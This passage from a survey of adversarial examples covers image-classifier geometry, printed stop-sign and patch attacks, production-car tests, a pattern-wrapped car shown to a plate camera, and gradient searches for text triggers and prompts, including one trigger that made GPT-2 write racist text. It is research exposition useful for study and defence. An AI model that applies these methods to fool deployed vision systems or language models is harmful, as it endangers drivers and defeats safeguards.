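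The samples' appearance also changed, but only near the end of the range. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the participation ratio ran from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", and every sample looked like noise. In a network with 71%, samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognizable, and these classes had ratios between 80 and 140. Most samples from robust networks remained unrecognizable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from earlier work, in which images built pixel by pixel to make two robust networks disagree often showed nothing people could identify.

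The researchers repeated the main measurements on ImageNet with a threshold of 0.8. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, and the ratio again fell as robust accuracy rose.

The dimension of the high-confidence sets cannot be the only thing that determines how easy a network is to attack, however. With 250 dimensions, the toy model's first term is still 470, which corresponds to about 100 levels. By that measure, the most robust networks should be almost as hard to fool as a set with only 10 dimensions would be, but RobustBench's attacks on CIFAR-10, limited to 8 levels, still succeed on more than a quarter of the pictures. Part of the reason is that these attacks only have to make the network give some wrong answer, not reach a chosen class with 90% confidence.

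### How much the noise start matters

Every sample began as static, which already varies in every direction. This is a serious problem for the standard networks, because the search barely changes the image before the probability passes 0.9, and a million samples from such a network are still nearly pure static.

Before any search, N random images with D independent values each have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). For a million images of CIFAR-10's size, that is 3,063, so the measured value of about 3,060 is almost exactly the dimension of the starting points. The experiment does confirm that nearly every piece of static is a tiny change away from every class, but the participation ratio adds little to that finding about distance. The result for the string of random letters fits this reading, since the measurement would give a similar number for any label that the search can reach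 quickly.

A critic reran the analysis starting from images of a single color instead, and the participation ratio dropped to about 3. Such images differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so this number also mostly reflects the starting points.

The paper's appendix includes a partial check. The researchers started searches for the class "truck" from photographs of other things and compared the distances with those from static. The two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and the distance from photographs was consistently a little shorter. This supports applying the distance results to real pictures, which are what an attacker cares about. The comparison does not cover dimension, however. A short search from photographs should produce samples about as varied as the photographs themselves, and therefore a much lower participation ratio.

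The low values for robust networks are harder to dismiss. The search for these networks also begins with static of about 3,063 dimensions, but it ends with samples that have a ratio of about 250, so it must have moved the images a long way and made them more alike.

A method that does not depend on the spread of the starting points gives better evidence for the high values. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut random slices through image space in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, which shares two authors with the 2026 work. Their method relies on the fact that a line and a plane in a room will usually meet, because their dimensions add up to at least three, while two lines will usually miss. If a random slice with d dimensions reliably meets a class's region, the region must have about D − d dimensions.

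Fort and colleagues placed each slice through a training picture from a different class and searched only within the slice for an image with a high probability of the target class. On CIFAR-10, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a probability of 50%, so every class's region has more than 3,000 dimensions. They also tried other kinds of starting point and found that the choice had no effect. So the regions do extend in almost every direction, although the participation ratio of samples that began as static is weak evidence of this.

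The comparison with people is also flawed because photographs of cats are only a small part of the images that a person would call a cat. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any faint static is added, so the human set also extends in all 3,072 directions. The same critic added noise to pictures and surrounded objects with it, keeping them recognizable, and measured about 250 dimensions, which happens to match the most robust networks. For a fair comparison, people would need to judge samples drawn in the same way as the network's, and most of those samples look like noise. People do reject a vast number of images that a network accepts, but comparing 10 with 3,060 does not measure the difference.

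### Whether high dimension is the cause

The evidence from the 18 networks is correlational. None of them was trained to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds, and the researchers count this in favor of their hypothesis. But most of the robust networks had adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when an attacker changes a picture slightly. That training could push the regions of other classes away from ordinary pictures and lower the measured dimension as a side effect. Some relation between distance and dimension is also built into the method, because when the search has only a short way to go, its samples remain noise and their participation ratio stays high.

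A direct test would be to train a network to have a lower dimension, without using adversarial examples, and see whether its robust accuracy rises. If the dimension fell but the network stayed just as easy to fool, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Using random slices, Fort and colleagues compared many networks with ordinary training and found that those with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and with 15 common kinds of image damage, such as a poor camera might cause. The regions also had higher dimension in wider networks and in networks trained on larger datasets. But averaging the outputs of several networks improved accuracy while lowering the dimension.

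The group then trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. This network's regions had fewer dimensions than those of a network that had learned the real classes, yet it was useless on new pictures, so low dimension alone does not improve recognition. These tests did not include calculated perturbations, so they don't contradict the 2026 correlation outright, but they show that its sign depends on which networks one compares and what kind of robustness one measures.

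An older explanation for this vulnerability is the number of dimensions in the images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes and attacking different kinds of networks at each size. At higher resolutions, attackers needed less distortion to succeed equally often. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose.

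Theorists had predicted something like this. One theorem that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review treats images as points in a cube with n dimensions. Suppose that a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, and let γ be the average squared change per value that an attacker may make. The chance that the classifier either gets a random picture of this class wrong already, or does so after such a change, is at least

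1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

U is the highest density of the class's pictures anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube. In that case, for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a change of 8 levels, the chance is above 99.999%, however good the classifier is.

Real pictures are not spread like that. If the pictures in a class occupy less than about 1/146,000 of the cube, U is so large that the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the cube occupied by real classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorem does not make adversarial examples unavoidable for those classes. Their networks still became easier to fool at higher resolution. They leave open whether this is due to the interaction between geometry and real pictures or to how the networks are built.

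## Stop signs, patches and other physical objects

In the attacks described so far, the model received almost exactly the pixel values that a search had computed. An attacker who puts a pattern on a real object can't control those values as precisely, because the camera's distance and angle vary, and so does the light. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether this variation would protect self-driving cars. Printed patterns have since fooled many research models and a few production cars, but they failed in 28 of 30 setups in the largest test on production cars.

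### What a printed pattern must survive

A sign that covers a few pixels from far away covers thousands when the car is close. Fine details in a pattern disappear at a distance, and the pattern looks narrower from the side. Sunlight, weather and dirt change the colors. Eykholt and colleagues, who made the altered stop sign, list two more difficulties. Printers cannot produce every color and get others slightly wrong. The attacker also controls only the sign, whereas most digital perturbations cover the whole picture, including the background.

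Some perturbations still work after being printed. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples on paper and viewed them through a smartphone camera, and a classifier still got some of them wrong. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* credits them with first showing that such attacks work in the physical world.

In 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced a method for handling larger changes, called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of random changes t that the object may undergo, such as rotation, resizing and dimming. The search then looks for an altered object x′ that makes the average loss for the chosen wrong answer as low as possible:

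E[loss(t(x′), target)]

E stands for the average over the random changes. At each step, the program applies a batch of these changes and follows the gradient of the average loss. A limit on the average difference between the altered and original objects keeps the perturbation small.

Suppose one pattern gives the wrong answer a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives it 60% from both. The first has an average loss of about 2.3, and the second about 0.5. The search therefore favors patterns that work fairly well from every angle over patterns that work almost perfectly from one. Athalye's group used the method to 3D-print objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, including a turtle that the classifier usually labeled a rifle.

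Also in 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues made an adversarial patch, a small printed picture that pushes a classifier toward one chosen class. The patch works in any position and on any picture, like the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli's group, but it is plainly visible and covers only part of the scene. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) uses it as one of several patch attacks to test a defense that changes the signs' design.

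### The stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues wanted one set of stickers to work from many positions. They searched for a pattern δ that minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target)]

M is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that removes the pattern everywhere except where the stickers will go. The first term keeps the change small, and the constant λ sets its weight. The last term is the average loss over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern to fit the sign in each picture.

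The non-printability score (NPS) is calculated by multiplying each color's differences from all the colors the printer can produce, then adding up the products for every color in the pattern. A printable color adds zero to the score because one of its differences is zero. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues introduced the score in earlier work, where they attacked face recognition with patterns printed on eyeglass frames.

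Athalye's group had simulated all the variation. Eykholt's group thought simulation might miss some physical effects, so they also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. They then added simulated changes in cropping, brightness and shape.

The group built two classifiers for the tests. LISA-CNN recognizes 17 common US road signs and was correct on 91% of its test pictures. GTSRB-CNN recognizes German signs, but the group had no German stop sign to test on, so they replaced the German stop signs in its data with American ones. GTSRB-CNN was correct on 95.7% of its test pictures and on 99.4% of 181 photographs the group took of stop signs.

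For the stationary tests, the group photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A position counted as a success only if the classifier recognized the unaltered sign from there and gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label. For the drive-by tests, the group mounted a smartphone on a car and drove straight toward the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier processed every tenth frame, because a self-driving car would probably also skip frames and take a majority vote among the resulting labels.

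| Altered object | Classifier | Chosen wrong label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a full-size poster with faint changes | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with stickers that resemble graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
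| Right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | Not tested |

The black and white stickers worked on LISA-CNN from all 15 positions, but sometimes only by a small margin. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The poster produced more confident errors, averaging about 81%.

Changing the viewing angle could also make the attack fail. GTSRB-CNN labeled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence from 15 feet straight ahead, but "Stop" with 90% confidence from the same distance at 15 degrees to the side. Each stationary success rate comes from only 15 positions, so one position changes it by almost seven percentage points, and small differences between the rates mean little.

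The group had cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had in the search. When they cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Any wrong label for a stop sign may be dangerous in a car, and the stickers produced a wrong label 90% of the time on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN.

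The method also worked on household objects. One sticker on a microwave made Inception v3 label it a phone from nine of ten positions. A sticker on a coffee mug made the model label it a "cash machine" in 71.4% of the pictures and give it other wrong labels in the rest.

The study did not test a production car. The group built both road-sign classifiers and knew their weights, and the car in the drive-by tests only carried the phone. The results show that a printed pattern can still work when the viewpoint changes, which some researchers had doubted.

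### The dispute over moving cameras and detectors

Jiajun Lu and colleagues had raised these doubts in a 2017 paper, *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. A moving camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern that works from only a few of them may have no effect on the car's behavior. They also pointed out that cars need detectors, which find and label each object in a scene, whereas a classifier only labels an already cropped picture. In their experiments, altered road signs did not fool the detectors of the time.

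Eykholt's group answered the objection about viewpoints with drive-by tests. Their poster, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, concludes that changes in viewpoint do not reliably protect a classifier, because the search for an adversarial example can take them into account. The original study did not cover object detectors, but the group later adapted the method to attack one called YOLO.

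Opinion on detectors changed more slowly. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* still reported that adversarial road signs were not currently dangerous to detectors. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six works published since 2017 in which patches or posters hid a real sign from a detector or made it report a sign that was not there. Three of the four people who wrote *No Need to Worry* also wrote the earliest of these works.

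The claim that physical patterns cannot fool detectors proved wrong. Their effect on cars sold to the public remained unclear for longer. Only two of the six works tested the patterns on a commercial vehicle, one on a Tesla and the other on an unnamed model.

### One production car on a test track

A security team at Harman International, an automotive supplier, carried out the first successful attack on a production car's sign recognition. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs so that the car's system would detect a different limit. They had no access to the car's software, so they computed the patterns on their own classifiers and relied on the same patterns fooling the car's system. They restricted the changes to shades of gray, which made them look like wear or sun damage.

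Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, and the team initially expected fewer than 5% to work. So they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from many angles, and tested the pictures on a classifier they had not used to make the patterns. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the usable angles. The team chose some of these by hand and printed them.

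The team tested the printed signs on a track in Israel's Negev desert, at speeds of 30 to 70 kilometers per hour. They drove several laps over a few hours, in changing light, and read the recognition system's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap.

This rate applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection, so it doesn't measure how often a new pattern would work. It also depends on how the team defined success. Some signs unexpectedly made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and the team counted these as successes. They counted the attack as a failure if the system ignored the sign, although a driver who relied on the system would have missed the speed limit.

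Morgulis and colleagues also describe a study in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on an electronic display in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road could make the car's lane-detection system detect a false lane, but it had not demonstrated this in real driving conditions.

### Four production cars and three published attacks

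Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, but named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized stop signs, two recognized speed limits, and one recognized both.

Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a sign keep the car from detecting it. They chose three published methods that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. RP2 is the detector version of the Eykholt group's method. The other two, SIB and FTE, come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). None of the three had publicly released code, so the group rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as reported,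 or better, on the models used in the original papers.

The group computed each attack on two open detectors and tried it on a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. The two detectors and five combinations of car and sign made ten setups per attack. The cars drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the empty roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

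| Attack | Success on other research models, as originally reported | Setups in which it fooled a production car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In the two successful setups, the car missed the altered stop sign on all three drives. In the other 28, the car being tested displayed the altered sign every time. Both successful setups used the same car, the one that recognized both stop signs and speed limit signs, and none of the attacks made it miss the speed limit sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time, so the misses were not ordinary mistakes.

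Success on research models poorly predicted success on the cars. FTE had the best record on research models, and its designers had reported that it also fooled a commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had transferred in less than a fifth of the original tests, yet it reliably hid the stop sign from one car.

The sample is small, and the cars drove much more slowly than normal traffic. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by the five candidate brands, but the group did not test one of those brands, and models from the same brand may use different systems.

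Maps can't explain the failures, because no map would contain signs the group had put up temporarily on a roof. Wang and colleagues looked instead at what the cars do with a sign after detecting it.

### Why a car's memory of a sign matters

The group parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When the group drove the cars past where the sign had been, three of the four responded as if it were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it.

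If the car detects a sign even once, for as little as a second, it will remember it. This makes hiding a sign harder, because the stickers must work throughout the car's approach. It also helps an attacker make a false sign appear, since one brief detection is enough.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign. If fᵢ is the attack's success rate in stretch i, then

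hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

An attack that works half the time in each of five stretches has an average success rate of 50% across the frames. If the system remembers every sign it detects, the attack hides a real sign only 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵), because it has to work in all five stretches, but it makes a false sign appear 96.9% of the time, because it has to work in only one.

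The group then tested the three hiding attacks outdoors on printed stop signs and recorded how often research detectors missed the signs from up to 30 meters away. The detectors had no memory, so the group used the formula to estimate the effect of memory at normal speeds. The table covers tests on the model used to compute each attack, whose weights the attacker knows, and on six other models.

| Attack | Known model, frames hidden | Known model, with memory | Other models, frames hidden | Other models, with memory |
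|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 hid the sign from the known model in every frame at 25 to 30 meters, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 meters. A car with memory would almost certainly detect the sign during that last stretch. SIB also has a version that makes false stop signs appear. Per frame, it succeeded on the known model only about a third as often as the hiding version. Against a car with memory, however, its estimated success rate was 87.6% on the known model and 64.2% on the others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding version.

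These estimates multiply the success rates as if each stretch were an independent trial. But a pattern that fools a detector at 20 meters may be more likely to fool it at 15 as well, in which case the true success rate for hiding would be higher than the formula gives. Wang's own tests on the cars cast doubt on the assumption of independence, because the results were all or nothing over three drives, as one would expect if the stretches tend to succeed or fail together.

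Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the production cars. The one car without memory displayed the stop sign in all six setups, while the car that missed the sign in two setups had memory. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the patterns did not transfer to these cars' secret models. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor, and could not examine the cars' software to find others.

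The study did not cover attacks that make a car read one sign as another, like those of Morgulis and colleagues. The effect of memory on these attacks depends on which reading the system keeps. If later readings replace earlier ones, a speed-limit attack has to succeed close to the sign. If the system keeps its first reading, the attack has to succeed at the start of the approach.

### Stripes that distort distance

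Patterns can also cause errors other than wrong labels. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi and her team report that stripes and other repeated patterns make systems with two cameras misjudge distances.

Such systems compare the pictures from two cameras that sit side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. For two parallel cameras,

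distance = focal length × space between the cameras / shift between the pictures

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 20 centimeters apart, an object 20 meters away shifts by 10 pixels between their pictures. To find the shift, the system must match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. Stripes make this ambiguous because each one looks like its neighbors. If they repeat every 5 pixels, matching a stripe with its neighbor gives a shift of 15 or 5 pixels, and the object seems to be about 13 or 40 meters away.

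In one test, Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, when it was actually farther away. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough to cause the error. The university's announcement does not give the size of the errors or how often they occurred.

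This weakness has a different cause from the errors with road signs. The stripes interfere with matching two pictures, which conventional algorithms do without training, and no one has to search for a special pattern. Rampazzi points out that the problem can also arise naturally, for example when a robot approaches a striped fence. Her team changed the software to recognize repeated patterns and keep conventional algorithms from choosing the wrong match. They also modified the AI models, and tested these defenses in simulations and on a real vehicle.

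### The patterned Toyota and the Flock camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a chaotic pattern and driven past a camera made by Flock, whose license plate readers are common on American streets. He held the demonstration with the car-video producer Donut Media at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

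The camera recorded the car, and anyone watching the footage would see it, but Swearingen claims that the software did not classify it as a car. This could matter to a driver because the software also logs plates and triggers alerts, as Bitdefender explains.

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses a model that generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it if the software still recognizes the object. Swearingen reports about 31 million tests over the past year and says the model has produced patterns that defeat all 11 detection algorithms he tried. These tests were part of developing the patterns and did not involve driving past a camera.

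Accounts of the 11 algorithms differ. TechSpot describes them all as open source and says they include software used in systems associated with Flock. *DarkCogswell* (2026), an enthusiastic description of the project on hamradio.my, says they include models extracted from deployed cameras. If one of those models came from a Flock camera, the demonstration partly tested the pattern on a system it was designed to defeat. Otherwise, the demonstration depended on transfer, which failed in most of Wang's setups.

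The public evidence for the wrap is a single test, which Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported before Donut Media had released its video. The article repeats Flock's statement that its system can identify a vehicle by make, model, color, decals and other visible details as well as by its plate, but it includes no response from the company to the test. One successful pass does not show how often the wrap works, at what distances or in what light, or whether the camera would have classified the same car without it. Repeated drives with and without the wrap could settle the last question.

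Products meant to defeat face recognition raise similar doubts. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. For a driver, a wrap that fails could be worse than no wrap, because its pattern makes the car easy for anyone viewing the footage to recognize.

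## How a search finds unreadable prompts

A program that searches for text can't take the small steps that work for pixels, because it can only swap one whole token for another. With a prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 500,000 possible single-token swaps, and testing each one takes a run of the model. Most of the searches described here use the gradient to choose which few swaps to test.

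### Estimating the effect of a swap

A token's embedding is a list of ordinary numbers, so the program can compute how the loss changes with each of them, just as it can for pixels. If it simply moved the embedding a small step, the result would almost never be the embedding of a real token. Instead, it uses the gradient to compare the tokens that exist:

change in loss ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

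The dot means that the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the old embedding is (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). Three candidate tokens then get these estimates:

| Candidate's embedding | New minus old | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.3) | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 |
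| (0.4, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | (0, −0.5) | 0 + 0.5 = +0.5 |

Because the goal is a low loss, the program tries (−0.6, 0.3) first. It puts that token into the prompt and runs the model to get the true loss. This check matters because the gradient describes the loss only near the old embedding, and a swap moves far from it. Suppose the loss was 2.0 before the swap, and the estimates are 1.4 for (−0.6, 0.3) and 1.7 for (0.4, 0.5). If the true losses are 2.1 and 1.6, the program keeps (0.4, 0.5).

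Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this kind of estimate for attacks on text classifiers. Running the model once forward and once backward is enough to rank every possible swap. They tested it on a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. In a story about the 100th birthday of the South African township Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. By changing at most a tenth of the characters in a story, the search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories tested, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. People who sorted the stories by topic did almost as well on the altered versions, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5% on the originals.

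Swapping whole words was much less effective. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier's answer should change. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only swaps between words of the same part of speech with similar embeddings. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had labeled correctly.

### Triggers that work on any text

An attacker can avoid this problem by leaving the original text alone and adding words to it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that push a model toward a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. These triggers are the text version of the universal perturbations that work on most pictures. The search minimizes the average loss for the chosen answer over many texts:

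E[loss(trigger + text, target)]

The search starts with a filler trigger such as "the the the" and computes the average gradient over a batch of texts. For each position, it picks perhaps 20 promising tokens, tests them on the batch and keeps the few best versions of the trigger before moving to the next position. A variant that moved the embeddings a small step and then chose the nearest real tokens took longer to reach a good trigger.

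One trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The search excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

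A single added word can mislead models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. It cut the accuracy of another model, which was not used in the search, from 90.9% to 0.5%. "Nobody" can change what a sentence means, but "championship", which negates nothing, cut the first model's accuracy to 0.8%.

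The training data explains much of this result. In the dataset, "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then chose words by this statistic instead of searching, and found that "no" cut one model's accuracy on these pairs to 2.3%. The search had found a shortcut that the models had learned from their data. The same statistic did not fully explain the triggers for models that answer questions about a paragraph.

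The method also worked on models that write text. A nonsense string of six tokens made a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same string made a larger version do so 58% of the time.

### AutoPrompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks in a text, had already learned. To classify a film review, the program adds a few tokens after the review, followed by a blank. The best tokens for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The program classifies the review as positive if words such as "marvelous" are together more probable in the blank than words such as "worse", and as negative if they are less probable.

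The search for the added tokens works as follows:

1. Fill all the positions with a placeholder.
2. Take a batch of labeled examples and use the gradient to list the tokens, often 10 or 100, that should most raise the probability of the correct labels in one position.
3. Run the model with each listed token on a separate batch and keep the best one.
4. Repeat, measure the prompt on a further set of examples after each round, and return the best prompt found during the whole search.

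The prompts did better than hand-written ones on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Judging film reviews | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% |
| Recalling facts | BERT | 31.1% | 43.3% |
| Finding facts in a given sentence | BERT | 69.1% | 90.7% |

The group also tested how well the models could classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a set with equal numbers of each, RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy with AutoPrompt, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 84.0% for a BERT model with extra training on the task. On two other datasets, which test paraphrase and entailment, neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance.

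The fact-recall test consists of sentences such as "Obama was born in", followed by a blank. To keep the search from putting the answers into the prompt, Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and every answer that appeared in the training data. For the position an athlete plays, the search found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but clearly about sports. The results varied widely by type of fact. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 55% for the kind of music a performer plays, but fell from 74% to 40% for the place a city is the capital of.

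BERT's high score for finding facts in a sentence partly reflects facts it had already learned in training. Replacing the facts in the sentences with false ones lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.7% to 56.4%.

AutoPrompt's advantage is not due only to its odd wording. The film-review test compared it with a single hand-written prompt that had one answer word for each class, "fantastic" and "terrible". AutoPrompt learned from labeled reviews and could use several answer words per class. Going from one answer word to three improved accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, more than RoBERTa's entire 6-point advantage over the hand-written prompt. Changing the number of added tokens made little difference.

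Shin and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) includes a baseline for the fact-recall test that always chooses the most common answer for each type of fact. This baseline was right 26.9% of the time, although it had the advantage of taking those answers from the test itself. Across 15 models, AutoPrompt averaged 32.6% and hand-written prompts 22.0%. AutoPrompt scored below the baseline on five of the models, including all four versions of GPT-2, and below the hand-written prompts on three.

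The prompts also transferred poorly between different kinds of models. Those found on the smaller BERT scored 50.1% on that model and 47.0% on a larger BERT, but only 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. Using BERT to propose tokens and another model, T5, to choose among them raised the average across all 15 models from 26.9% to 29.5%, but some other pairs did worse than a single model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) found that AutoPrompt's prompts also transferred poorly between datasets for the same task.

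### Evil twins

AutoPrompt needs examples with correct answers. Melamed and colleagues needed only a model's own responses, because they wanted a string with the same effect as a particular ordinary prompt. They gave the original prompt p* to Vicuna, collected 100 responses, d₁ to d₁₀₀, and searched for the prompt p that makes these responses most probable. This is a maximum-likelihood problem, and the quantity to maximize is

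log P(d₁ | p) + log P(d₂ | p) + … + log P(d₁₀₀ | p)

Solving it also minimizes their estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of how much the two prompts' responses differ:

divergence ≈ average of [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

The search can't affect the term with p*, so it reduces the divergence by making the responses more probable under p. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response is about 80 times as probable after the original prompt as after the twin. That factor is for the whole response, and over 100 tokens it corresponds to a difference of about 4.5% per token. A divergence of 16.3 corresponds to a factor of about 12 million, or about 18% per token over the same length.

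The search resembles AutoPrompt's. It uses the gradient to list promising tokens for every position, tests a selection of them, and makes the best swap. It can start from arbitrary tokens or from a readable prompt that GPT-4 suggested after seeing the responses. The group's results for "Describe the star formation process" show how much the outcome can vary:

| Prompt | Where it came from | Divergence |
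|---|---|---|
| "What is the star formation process?" | GPT-4 | 0.7 |
| "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" | Search starting from a GPT-4 suggestion | 4.4 |
| "stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed" | Search starting from arbitrary tokens | 5.3 |
| "Describe the process by which a star is formed." | GPT-4 | 13.2 |
| "What leads to the creation of new stars?" | GPT-4 | 16.3 |

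The twin that scored 4.4 matched much better than the GPT-4 suggestion it started from, which scored 16.3. But another GPT-4 suggestion matched much better than the twin. Unreadable strings can therefore do better than some sensible rewordings, but not necessarily all of them.

The measure also seems to depend heavily on wording. "Describe the process by which a star is formed" means the same as the original but scored 13.2. The best match repeats the phrase "the star formation process", which may make a model more likely to produce the same response. A low divergence means that two prompts lead to similar text, which is a stricter test than whether they ask for the same thing.

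Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestions produced a closer match than GPT-4 alone in 92% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did so in only 54%. Much of the success therefore depended on starting from readable text, pieces of which often remain in the final string. Some searches failed to get close. For "I started eating healthier", the best of three garbled strings that began with GPT-4's suggestions still had a divergence of 17.7.

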